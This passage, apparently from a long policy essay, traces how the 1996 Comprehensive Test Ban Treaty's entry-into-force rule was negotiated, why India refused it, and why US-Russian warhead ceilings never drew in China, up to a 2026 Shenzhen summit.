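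Ramaker later said that he meant the rule as a placeholder. He was under heavy pressure from Russia and Britain, and senior Dutch officials told Johnson that China and Russia would have rejected any draft without a strict rule. He chose this version because no delegation had formally proposed it, so nobody would defend it out of pride. But Russia promptly said it was satisfied and called the text final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it too. After that, he couldn't loosen the rule without taking something away from them.

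The scientists who had designed the monitoring network were dismayed, because they had spent years persuading countries to host stations, and hosting one would now put a country on a list of states that had to ratify. India called the rule coercive and on 26 June withdrew its facilities from the network. It had offered five, including a seismic array at Gauribidanur and a laboratory in Mumbai, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The withdrawal also showed that the list would not work, since a country could leave it by declining to host anything.

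### The compromise that came too late

On 20 June, Ramaker circulated an alternative with two stages. For the first five years, the treaty would still need all the station hosts to ratify. After that, it would take effect automatically if at least 75 states had ratified, unless one of them asked for a conference. The conference could then bring it into force by a two-thirds vote. To reassure Egypt and Pakistan, the proposal let any state that had ratified but opposed the decision put off its own membership until every state on the original list had ratified.

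This would have given the strict rule five years to work and then a way out if it failed. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected it. The proposal was complicated and still relied on the list of station hosts that India was about to leave. Johnson thinks a version might have succeeded if Ramaker had put it in the May draft instead of the British formula.

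Delegates met on the evening of 26 June to discuss it. Weston reportedly told India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, that her country was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and she replied that India was no longer a colony and could not be bullied. Weston also offended Germany and Japan by telling them that their only role was to pay for the treaty. Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican diplomat in charge, took the tired silence that followed as a lack of support for the new formula. He asked each delegation whether it could accept the May rule instead. They seem to have thought he was asking whether they had instructions to oppose it, and only India rejected it.

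President Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon that began the next day, and the British government told Weston to be more flexible. But Ramaker presented his revised text on 28 June, the deadline he had set. The US government had paid little attention to the entry rule until June, and in early July it decided that reopening the rule might lead to the loss of the whole treaty.

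### Three tests, 44 names

The revised text contains the rule that became Article XIV, under which the treaty enters into force 180 days after all the states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. A state is on the list if it meets three criteria. An analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explains their purposes.

To be on the list, a state had to be a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996. The conference had expanded from 38 members to 61 the day before, adding Israel and North Korea among others. A cutoff two days earlier would have included India and Pakistan but not Israel or North Korea.

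The state must also appear in an IAEA table of countries with either power reactors or research reactors. This requirement left out conference members such as New Zealand and connected the list reasonably, if indirectly, with nuclear weapons. A country could not get off this list by withdrawing an offer, as a station host could, because the annex refers to editions of the tables already in print. The two criteria left out countries that had reactors but no seat in the conference. An IAEA list that the negotiators had used in 1995 contained 68 names.

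Finally, the state must have formally participated in the conference's 1996 session. This requirement excluded Yugoslavia, whose seat was empty because governments disagreed over which country, if any, had inherited it. Naming Yugoslavia in the treaty might have implied an answer. Johnson says the wording also kept out Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. The FAS analysis mentions only Yugoslavia.

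The Indian magazine Frontline later described the clause as the product of backroom manoeuvres to bind India, Pakistan, Israel and similar states. The FAS analysis describes the same purpose in milder terms. To include eight countries, the drafters gave a veto to 36 others. Bangladesh, one of the 36, told the conference that as one of the world's poorest nations it would have to decide on ratification by "budgetary arithmetic".

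Bangladesh did ratify, as did most of the others. UNODA lists nine missing states, and only Egypt, Iran and North Korea come from the 36. The other six are all of the original eight except Britain and France, which have ratified. A shorter list that openly named just those eight would therefore have left the treaty in much the same position.

### What the ratifying states can still do

Canada proposed the conference that Article XIV provides for if the treaty is not in force after three years. India feared that the conference's "measures" to speed up ratification might mean sanctions, so Ramaker put on record that they did not. Supporters of the strict rule made clear that the conference could not waive the missing ratifications either. The resulting meeting, which several delegates called a "handwringing conference", is limited to deciding by consensus how to encourage the remaining states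 to ratify.

The members cannot amend the treaty to shorten the list, because the amendment procedure becomes available only after entry into force. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, therefore returned to Austria's proposal. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it or "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". The test ban treaty does not mention provisional application, but Johnson suggests that the ratifying states could meet, adopt a protocol and ask the UN General Assembly to endorse it. States that had ratified would be included unless they opted out, and signatories could opt in. Other treaties have been applied provisionally, such as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. But India, China and the United States were also negotiating states, and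 the convention does not specify whether a majority could agree without them.

The American objection of 1996 also still applies. Lederer reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of carrying out nuclear tests, which both deny. On-site inspections might help settle such a dispute, but they can begin only once the treaty is in force. Provisional application would not help much, because neither Russia nor China is among the ratifying states and each would have to agree to be inspected.

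### Do looser rules put more pressure on holdouts?

Johnson argues that a low threshold both starts a treaty sooner and makes it harder for reluctant governments to stay out. The example closest in time to the test ban is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons and opened for signature in January 1993. Under Article XXI, published by the US State Department as *Article XXI Entry into Force*, the convention would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the start date as 29 April 1997. At that point, neither the United States nor Russia, the only countries that admitted to having chemical weapons, had ratified.

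The American government now had a deadline to show the Senate. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996), officials warned that countries joining late would have to accept decisions made without them, while prompt ratification would guarantee a seat on the 41-member executive council. Documents collected by the Acronym Institute show that the Senate approved the convention on 24 April, five days before the deadline.

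The deadline probably helped, but it was not the only pressure. The same officials warned that American allies would have to restrict trade in chemicals with a country outside the convention, which could cost US companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. No comparable industry would lose sales if a country stayed outside a test ban. The deadline also failed to persuade Russia's parliament, which put off ratification at the last moment, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997), although Russia joined later that year.

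The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states. It took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature, and had 189 members by the end of 2008. France and China joined only in 1992. Had the treaty required all states with nuclear capabilities, those two alone would have delayed it for 22 years, and India, Pakistan and Israel would still be blocking it today. This is strong evidence that a rule that names few states lets a treaty start early and grow. But the treaty didn't bring in India, Pakistan or Israel, the three countries that Britain, Russia and China were trying to bind with the test ban in 1996.

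In practice, only the last listed state to join can be sure that its ratification counts, even though a strict rule requires them all. While several are missing, each can cite another's absence as a reason to wait. Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that China would ratify once American ratification was certain, Indian officials saw no point in reopening their debate before the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan was waiting for India. Such governments might wait for their rivals under any entry rule, but a looser one would let the treaty take effect for the other members in the meantime.

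### The case for waiting

Britain insisted on the list because, as the British minister David Davis told Parliament in June 1996, an effective treaty had to include the declared nuclear powers and every other nuclear-capable state that no existing agreement prevented from testing. A test ban among 60 countries that have already renounced nuclear weapons would take effect quickly but change almost nothing, since none of them was going to test. Davis rejected Ramaker's two-stage formula because it did not guarantee that all those nuclear-capable states would be included.

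That is a good argument against Japan's 30 states, but a weaker one against Sweden's 40 including the five nuclear powers. Those five had carried out all of the roughly 2,000 known nuclear explosions up to 1996 except India's in 1974. A ban that bound them would have changed a great deal even without India, Pakistan and Israel.

The five could also protect themselves by withdrawing if one of the three tested. Article IX lets a member leave on six months' notice, on much the same grounds as the 1963 treaty, whose founders had accepted a ban without China. Despite this exit and the five's large lead in weapons over India, three of the five insisted in 1996 that India ratify before the ban took effect.

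George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asian nuclear politics, warned in a memo early that June that the demand would turn the treaty into an explosive political issue in India. He wrote that making the treaty depend on India was "self defeating" if India was unlikely to join. On 20 June, Ghose told the conference that India could not subscribe to the treaty as it stood.

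## Why did India refuse the 1996 treaty, and what did the refusal cost?

On 2 April 1954, 42 years before Ghose's speech and a month after the American explosion at Bikini atoll, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" to halt nuclear tests. India signed the 1963 treaty less than a year after Chinese troops routed its army in a border war. In 1993 it joined the United States and more than a hundred other countries in sponsoring the UN resolution that called for talks on a complete ban. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry 1998), a study funded by the US Department of Energy, traces how India went from supporting a ban to vetoing it.

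### How India changed its mind

When the talks began in 1994, India wanted a permanent ban on nuclear explosions of every size. Britain and France wanted an exception for some tests of warhead safety, Russia for explosions of up to ten tons, and China for peaceful explosions. By the summer of 1996 the five nuclear powers had given up their exceptions, so India had won the ban it asked for in 1994. But by then it also wanted a disarmament timetable and a ban on laboratory work.

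The change came after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely at a conference in May 1995. India, which had never joined, did not even send an observer, and its officials and analysts were shocked at how easily the extension passed. Countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let that treaty lapse, so the test ban became their next chance to demand disarmament. China tested a bomb within days of the conference, and France soon announced a new series of tests. In January 1996, Ghose proposed tying the test ban to the elimination of all nuclear weapons within a "time-bound framework".

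Domestic politics also favoured refusal. The election that spring gave the country three governments in a few weeks, the last of them a weak coalition, and no party supported the treaty. Mistry thinks India could have signed in 1994, when the government had a majority and no election to face. He points out that Nehru, a strong prime minister, signed the partial test ban in 1963, while weaker successors kept India out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This pattern rests on very few cases, but it helps to explain why India's position hardened so quickly.

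### A timetable for disarmament

Ghose complained that the nuclear powers had ignored references to disarmament in the preambles of earlier treaties, so India wanted a disarmament commitment in the binding articles. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996), she said on 20 August that India wanted a promise to start negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons "within a reasonable span of time", but was not insisting on a particular date. The Acronym Institute recorded that negotiators accepted only one part of the wording India had proposed in January, a provision for conferences to review whether members were achieving the preamble's aims.

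John Holum, who directed the US arms control agency, answered that making one goal depend on another was "a sure way to fail at both". Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, noted that India had sponsored the 1993 resolution without any such condition. Pakistan also wanted a timetable, but Akram thought it unrealistic to demand one before the test ban could take effect. In August 1996, 28 of the conference's 30 non-aligned members proposed a separate programme to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2020. Most non-aligned countries then signed the test ban without that programme.

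India was right that the five nuclear powers meant to keep their weapons, and thirty years later all five still have them. But India had little bargaining power. The nuclear powers wanted its signature, though not nearly enough to promise to give up their arsenals in return.

### What laboratories could still do

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but allows other weapons research. In a subcritical test, for example, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can also simulate explosions on computers, using data from past tests, and study fusion with powerful lasers. Ghose argued that such methods would give the nuclear powers a new generation of weapons. The 1963 treaty had pushed testing underground, and India did not want testing to continue in laboratories under the new one.

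Evidence supported India's suspicion. The Acronym Institute described a $4 billion American programme to maintain nuclear weapons without exploding them, including a giant laser in California and subcritical tests in Nevada. France said that its last six explosions, in 1995 and 1996, had helped it calibrate its computer simulations. Richard Garwin, a former weapon designer, had argued in 1993 that inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture could keep existing American weapons reliable for decades. If he was right, the United States did not need the costly new facilities just to maintain its weapons, which made India's suspicion more plausible.

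Holum replied that keeping an old design safe was much easier than developing a new one with confidence. He listed projects that the ban would stop, such as X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. A ban on subcritical tests would also have been hard to verify. Nobody could have enforced it without watching laboratories and test sites around the clock, and few governments would have allowed that. India itself had called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993.

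India also took up some of the methods it had condemned. After its own tests in May 1998, the government announced that the data would help its scientists simulate explosions, and that they might add subcritical experiments if necessary. This makes India's objection to the treaty look less principled, but the objection was still accurate. France and China had made much the same complaint in 1963, and a state behind in AI could object to a cap on training runs for a similar reason.

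### China and Pakistan

On 20 June 1996 Ghose made an argument that India had not used before in these talks. She said that countries around India, meaning China and Pakistan, were continuing their weapons programmes "either openly or in a clandestine manner". She also said India could not accept limits on its own capability while other states refused to give up their weapons. China had tested a bomb twelve days earlier, and it carried out its 45th and last test on 29 July. India had carried out only one by then.

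Yet in March the Indian government had told the same conference that India did not need nuclear weapons for its security. Over the next three months India's government changed, but its neighbours did not become much more dangerous. Mistry adds that India's relations with China had improved since a border agreement in 1993, and that China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. K. Sundarji, a former head of the Indian army, wrote that even a flawed ban would help India, because it would hold back the Chinese and Pakistani nuclear programmes.

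Sundarji's argument applies better to Pakistan, which had not yet tested, than to China, which already had a large body of test data. Mistry accepts that a country can build a crude bomb like the one used on Hiroshima without testing it, but needs tests for more advanced designs. The treaty would have let India keep simple weapons and created no new danger, but it would have made catching up with China much harder.

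### Pressure without consent

India objected most strongly to Article XIV, the entry-into-force rule. Ghose said it was "unprecedented" for a sovereign country to lose its right to choose whether to join a treaty. This claim was legally weak. Ramaker stated for the record that the article left every state free to decide and placed no obligations on a state outside the treaty. In August the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, gave a formal assurance that the United States did not read the article as allowing sanctions. Inder Gujral, India's foreign minister, replied that one country's assurance could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty.

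Ghose also complained that the negotiators had changed the article after India announced that it would not join. The list of 44 appeared eight days after her speech of 20 June, but the May draft had already required India's ratification. In September 1994, India itself had said that countries "key to the success" of the ban must belong from the outset. Mistry infers that India expected at the time to be one of them.

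India had a better case about unequal treatment. In the summer of 1996, the United States insisted that nobody could reopen the text, but then agreed to a change that China demanded. The June draft had allowed a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council to approve an on-site inspection, while the August text required 30 votes. India asked, without success, for the treaty to take effect after any 65 states had ratified it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

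India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, later said that India would have let the treaty go forward if the entry rule had been dropped. This is believable, because India could then have stayed out without blocking the treaty for others. But Akram warned that any change to the rule would "destroy the consensus", and Britain, Russia and China also wanted to keep the rule. Dropping it might have lost the support of other countries whose ratification mattered.

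### Was India protecting its own bomb?

The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, said India opposed the ban just to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). Akram accused India of hypocrisy and recalled that it had described its 1974 bomb as a peaceful nuclear explosion. He said India had turned down Pakistan's proposals for a regional ban on nuclear weapons because it would accept only global measures that also bound the nuclear powers, yet it was now rejecting such a measure.

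India's actions support this reading. In December 1995 the New York Times reported that India was preparing a test. The government denied it, but there was some activity around the site of the 1974 explosion, and Mistry thinks the threat of sanctions helped prevent a test. The coalition government considered testing in 1997 and decided against it. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a nationalist party that wanted India to be openly nuclear-armed, took office in March 1998 and carried out tests on 11 and 13 May.

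The 1998 tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because a different government ordered them. Mistry found that the diplomats and analysts who had fought the treaty played little part in the decision. India's behaviour after the tests is better evidence. It immediately offered to accept parts of the treaty, and in September 1998 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations that India did not want to delay entry into force beyond September 1999, even though the nuclear powers had still promised no timetable for disarmament. Indian officials now said less about a timetable and sought an end to sanctions and better access to foreign technology.

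Still, India could have sincerely wanted disarmament while also wanting to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. In a 1994 poll of the Indian elite, 57 percent supported the existing policy of neither building nuclear weapons openly nor renouncing them. More than half of that group would have given up the option if the nuclear powers had agreed to a disarmament timetable. Ghose had also said openly that India would not accept limits on its capability while others kept their weapons. Nobody knows whether a real commitment to disarmament would have changed India's position, because the nuclear powers never offered one.

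### Australia takes the text to New York

India blocked the final text in the negotiating committee in mid-August, then refused to let the committee attach the text to its report. On 22 August India and Iran stopped the conference from sending the UN General Assembly even the report without the treaty. Belgium then asked the conference to issue the text as a document in Belgium's name, which put it into official circulation.

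The same day in New York, Australia's UN ambassador, Richard Butler, submitted a resolution asking the General Assembly to adopt the treaty. Butler said that India had torn up the conference's rules. Shah replied that the conference worked by consensus (United Nations, 1996). He had a point, because the rules gave every member the veto that India had used. Russia and China supported the treaty but declined to co-sponsor the resolution because they disliked the precedent of bypassing the conference.

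By 9 September the resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, which discouraged India and Iran from trying to amend the text. The assembly adopted the treaty the next day by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained.

This procedure removed India's veto over adopting the treaty but not over its entry into force, because Article XIV was still in the text. Ghose told the assembly that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force as long as it contained that article. So far, India has not signed and the treaty has not entered into force.

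### Who is still missing

According to a July 2026 fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026), 188 countries have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it. The nine signatories that have not ratified are a different group from the nine Annex 2 states whose ratification is still missing. The signatories include countries such as Somalia, whose ratification the treaty does not need to enter into force, while three of the missing Annex 2 states never signed.

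| Position in late 2026 | Annex 2 states |
|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified in 2000, revoked ratification in 2023 | Russia |

### Did India block the treaty or give others cover?

The treaty cannot enter into force until India and eight other states all ratify it. If India ratified, and Pakistan followed as its diplomats have suggested, seven states would still be missing. Their reasons have little to do with India. China and Russia, for example, both cite the lack of American ratification.

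In 1997 the Acronym Institute predicted that American senators might use India as an excuse not to consider the treaty until India, Pakistan and North Korea had signed. It also expected a fight over America's own weapons. President Clinton's officials feared that weapons laboratories and defence hawks would tell the Senate that a ban left the country defenceless, and the $4 billion laboratory programme was partly meant to win them over. When the Senate voted in October 1999, the treaty fell far short of the two-thirds it needed. An Indian signature might have weakened one of the opponents' arguments, but it would not have eased their doubts about the reliability of American warheads.

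The US Senate's vote against the treaty may have given India more cover than India's refusal gave the United States. A year before the vote, Vajpayee told the United Nations that India did not want to hold up the treaty. Afterward, India could point to the United States, as its officials were still doing in 2012. India blocked the treaty in Geneva and gave Pakistan a lasting reason to stay out, but the American refusal probably explains more of the deadlock since 1999.

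Some diplomats suspected in 1996 that Britain, Russia and China had wanted the strict entry rule so that, if they needed to test again in eight or ten years, they could say the treaty had never taken effect. The Acronym Institute allowed that this might be a far-fetched conspiracy theory, and later events have mostly counted against it, because Britain ratified and none of the three has openly tested since. But Russia's revocation of its ratification shows that a state can use other states' failure to ratify to loosen its own commitment.

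### What works without entry into force

The treaty's signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996. Its first meeting broke up in a quarrel over money and jobs, but by March 1997 it had a working secretariat. It now has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. Governments have paid for most of the monitoring system, though Mistry had warned that a long delay would lead them to question its cost. More than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities are operating, and the network detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Signatories receive the location, size, time and depth of a suspected explosion within hours.

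Countries have also largely observed the ban on testing, even though it has no legal force. After more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, countries have tested on only ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, according to the CTBTO. All of these tests were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed. The treaty is not the only reason for the decline, because the five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing before they signed. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. These national moratoria still matter, but a government can end its own at any time.

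India's refusal therefore did not lead to a return to regular testing worldwide, and its most direct harm was in South Asia. Signing would have obliged India not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which would have made its 1998 tests very hard to justify. Akram had warned in August 1996 that Pakistan would match any nuclear step India took, and Pakistan tested in the same month as India.

For other countries, India's refusal means that states that have ratified the treaty are still not bound by the ban itself, only by the interim duty that comes with signing. It also means that nobody can demand an on-site inspection. These gaps have mattered more since the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already done so, which they deny. All three countries have signed the treaty, but none is now among those that have ratified it.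 Lederer reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that a test by one country could lead others to follow.

The monitoring network can detect a sizeable explosion but may not be able to settle a dispute over a very small one. In 1997 the physicist Frank von Hippel pointed out that seismic readings cannot show how much of a small blast's energy was nuclear. It would also be hard to distinguish a permitted subcritical test from a tiny nuclear explosion by satellite. Inspectors might find more evidence on the ground. But under a rule China secured in August 1996, their visit would need 30 votes in the executive council, which does not yet exist.

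## Why have ceilings on strategic arsenals stayed between two states?

China signed the 1996 test ban, but it has never accepted a treaty limit on how many nuclear warheads it may hold. Nor have Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All the ceilings on strategic weapons have been bargains between Washington and Moscow. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined START I only because Soviet weapons were on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

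### From launchers to warheads

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. It froze each side at roughly what it had already built or was building, which was 1,710 launchers for the United States and about 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the smaller number because the agreement did not cover bombers, of which they had more, and because they were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Many senators still disliked it, and at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, Congress asked the president to make sure that any future treaty did not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

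Later treaties set equal ceilings for both sides. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments largely observed it until 1986. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed each 1,550 deployed warheads.

### Why two members were enough

In 1972 Soviet negotiators counted nine British and French missile submarines, in service or under construction, with 144 missiles. Those missiles equalled less than 4 percent of the launchers that SALT I allowed the two superpowers, so Washington and Moscow could leave everyone else out without much risk to the balance between them. Their arsenals are still far larger than any other country's. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research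 institute SIPRI, that the United States and Russia hold about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads and almost 86 percent of all warheads, including retired ones.

Similar arsenals also made ceilings easier to agree on, because the same limit could restrain both states. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) quotes Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who headed the Russian defence ministry's treaty directorate, as saying that nuclear arms control "should be an agreement between equals".

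Equality mattered for inspections too. New START let each side make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, so each revealed about as much as it learned. Buzhinsky asked whether Britain, in return for opening its "three-and-a-half nuclear submarines", would get to inspect Russia's whole arsenal. But inspections cannot explain why the first ceilings covered only two states, because SALT relied on spy satellites, which only the two superpowers then had. Inspectors came later, with the 1987 missile treaty and START I, so they probably did more to keep the ceilings bilateral than to make them bilateral in the first place.

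A third member would also have its own adversaries to deter. According to Buzhinsky, Russia's weapons are meant to deter the United States, Britain and France, America's to deter Russia and China, and China's to deter the United States and India. These aims can make it impossible to set ceilings that satisfy every member. For example, if Washington wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow wanted as many as Washington, both could be satisfied only if China had none.

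### Counting the states that were absent

Britain and France were left out of the treaties, but their submarines still figured in the bargaining. In its statement of May 1972, the Soviet Union counted NATO's submarines as a single fleet of up to 50, with up to 800 missiles. The United States had 41 of those submarines and 656 of the missiles. The Soviet Union also claimed the right to match any further allied submarines, but the two sides never had to settle that claim because Britain and France did not exceed nine between them before the agreement expired in 1977. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had dropped the demand for compensation in 1974, when he and President Ford agreed on the equal limits that became SALT II.

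The dispute returned in the early 1980s, when the superpowers negotiated over medium-range missiles in Europe. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, offered to reduce Soviet missiles there to 162, the number Britain and France had, if the United States cancelled its plan to station new missiles in Western Europe. President Reagan's government answered that the British and French forces were independent and that it could not bargain over them. Moscow considered a missile aimed at the Soviet Union equally dangerous whoever owned it. But Andropov's offer would have left the United States with no missiles of this kind in Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived.

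Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the claim in 1986, which cleared the way for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty a year later. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. West Germany's 72 Pershing missiles, for which the United States kept the warheads, remained a problem. Chancellor Helmut Kohl solved it by promising to scrap them once the superpowers had eliminated their own, which gave Moscow what it wanted without West Germany joining the treaty.

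China's absence was harder to deal with. The INF Treaty allowed its members no missiles of the class it covered, but this uniform limit would have affected countries very unequally. The United States and Russia had destroyed their missiles of this class by 1991. In 2017, the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. In 2007, the United States and Russia had invited other countries to adopt the ban, without success.

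When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he cited both Russia and China. The legal ground for the withdrawal, which took effect in August 2019, was a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing it in violation of the treaty, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). China had no obligations under the treaty. The Russian missile might have ended the treaty by itself, but China's missiles gave the United States less reason to try to save it.

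### The end of New START

In Trump's first term, the United States wanted China to join the talks on what would follow New START. At a meeting with Russia in Vienna in June 2020, the American delegation put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's. In February 2021, President Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START without China for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed.

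Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023 and said future talks would have to take account of the British and French arsenals, an old Soviet claim. In September 2025 he offered to keep the treaty's main limits for one year after it expired. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, then rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal", according to Kristensen and colleagues. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

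Russia says it will stay within the old limits for now, but outsiders can no longer verify this reliably. Its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, but loading some of the land-based missiles would take years.

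### Why China refuses

China officially argues that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025) assigns them "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament. Chinese officials have called three-way talks "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than China's.

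The gap is real, but China no longer specifies how large a cut it wants. In 1982 its foreign minister told the United Nations that China would join in disarmament if the superpowers stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. The world's total, nearly all of it American and Russian, has fallen from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,200. The two countries never met the rest of the condition, since both are still modernising their weapons. But China now asks for "drastic and substantive reductions" without giving a number, so neither Washington nor Moscow can know how far it would have to cut.

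Inspection would also be riskier for China than for the others. China has never published the size of its arsenal, and it argues in the white paper that each country should decide for itself how open to be. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, nearly all stored apart from their missiles. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where they are and still expect many to survive an attack, but a smaller arsenal depends more on secrecy. American missile defences make the problem worse, because a shield that could stop only a few dozen missiles would matter far more to China than to Russia. China and Russia have jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system.

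A simpler explanation is that China wants a bigger arsenal. Its stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that American intelligence believes China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Sean King, a consultant quoted by Feng (2026) in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, says Beijing "wants more nukes, not fewer". Feng adds that China's leaders distrust American calls for arms control, which they see as attempts to contain their armed forces.

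Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, doubts that China is racing to equal the United States. Zhang reads Chinese sources as showing that China's leaders have always sized the force according to who they think the main adversary is. They considered the force of the 1980s sufficient against the Soviet Union, but they do not consider it sufficient against the United States. If Zhang is right, the build-up is consistent with China's claim to keep only the minimum it needs, because that minimum rises with the threat. China might then one day accept a lower ceiling than America's, but probably not while its leaders think their present force is too small.

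### The case for including China

Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, argue that China's rise as a third nuclear superpower has made the old two-sided treaties "structurally inadequate". A ceiling shared only with Russia would hold American forces at a fixed level while China's grew, so American forces would become smaller each year relative to the combined forces of Russia and China. Kroenig and Mark Massa made a similar case five years earlier, when Biden extended New START.

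Kroenig and Marine rely on a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, which the US Defense Department published in 2022 but has left out of its reports since. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but China still has not reached that number. Kristensen and colleagues point out that even 1,500 would be less than half the current American stockpile. This comparison may be too reassuring, since most American warheads are in storage. If China deployed all 1,500, it would have nearly as many ready for use as New START allowed the United States.

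Kroenig and Marine do not expect an agreement soon but think negotiating could still serve American interests (Atlantic Council, *Marine published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026). It is less clear that limits with Russia should depend on China's participation. Washington gave up a ceiling that Moscow was willing to keep, and China has not accepted any limit in its place. *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* recommends separate, parallel negotiations with Russia and China, which would at least prevent one country's refusal from holding up talks with the other.

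### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for about 80 minutes, the first time the three countries' leaders had discussed nuclear arms together. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) repeats in its fourth and last point that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That point also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but doesn't mention limits. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt).

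The promise adds little to what already existed. The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing to any limits. China and the United States held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

There were two small signs of movement. That morning Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would cut his own arsenal by 2,000 weapons. If Trump's account is accurate, China has specified the size of the cut it wants, at least in conversation. The United States has fewer than 2,000 warheads deployed, so the request must refer to its whole stockpile of about 3,700. That cut would leave 1,700, still almost three times China's total. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*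 (2026) reports that Xi's published remarks also omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. Xi was the host, so he may have left it out simply to be polite.

### Three limits applied to three arsenals

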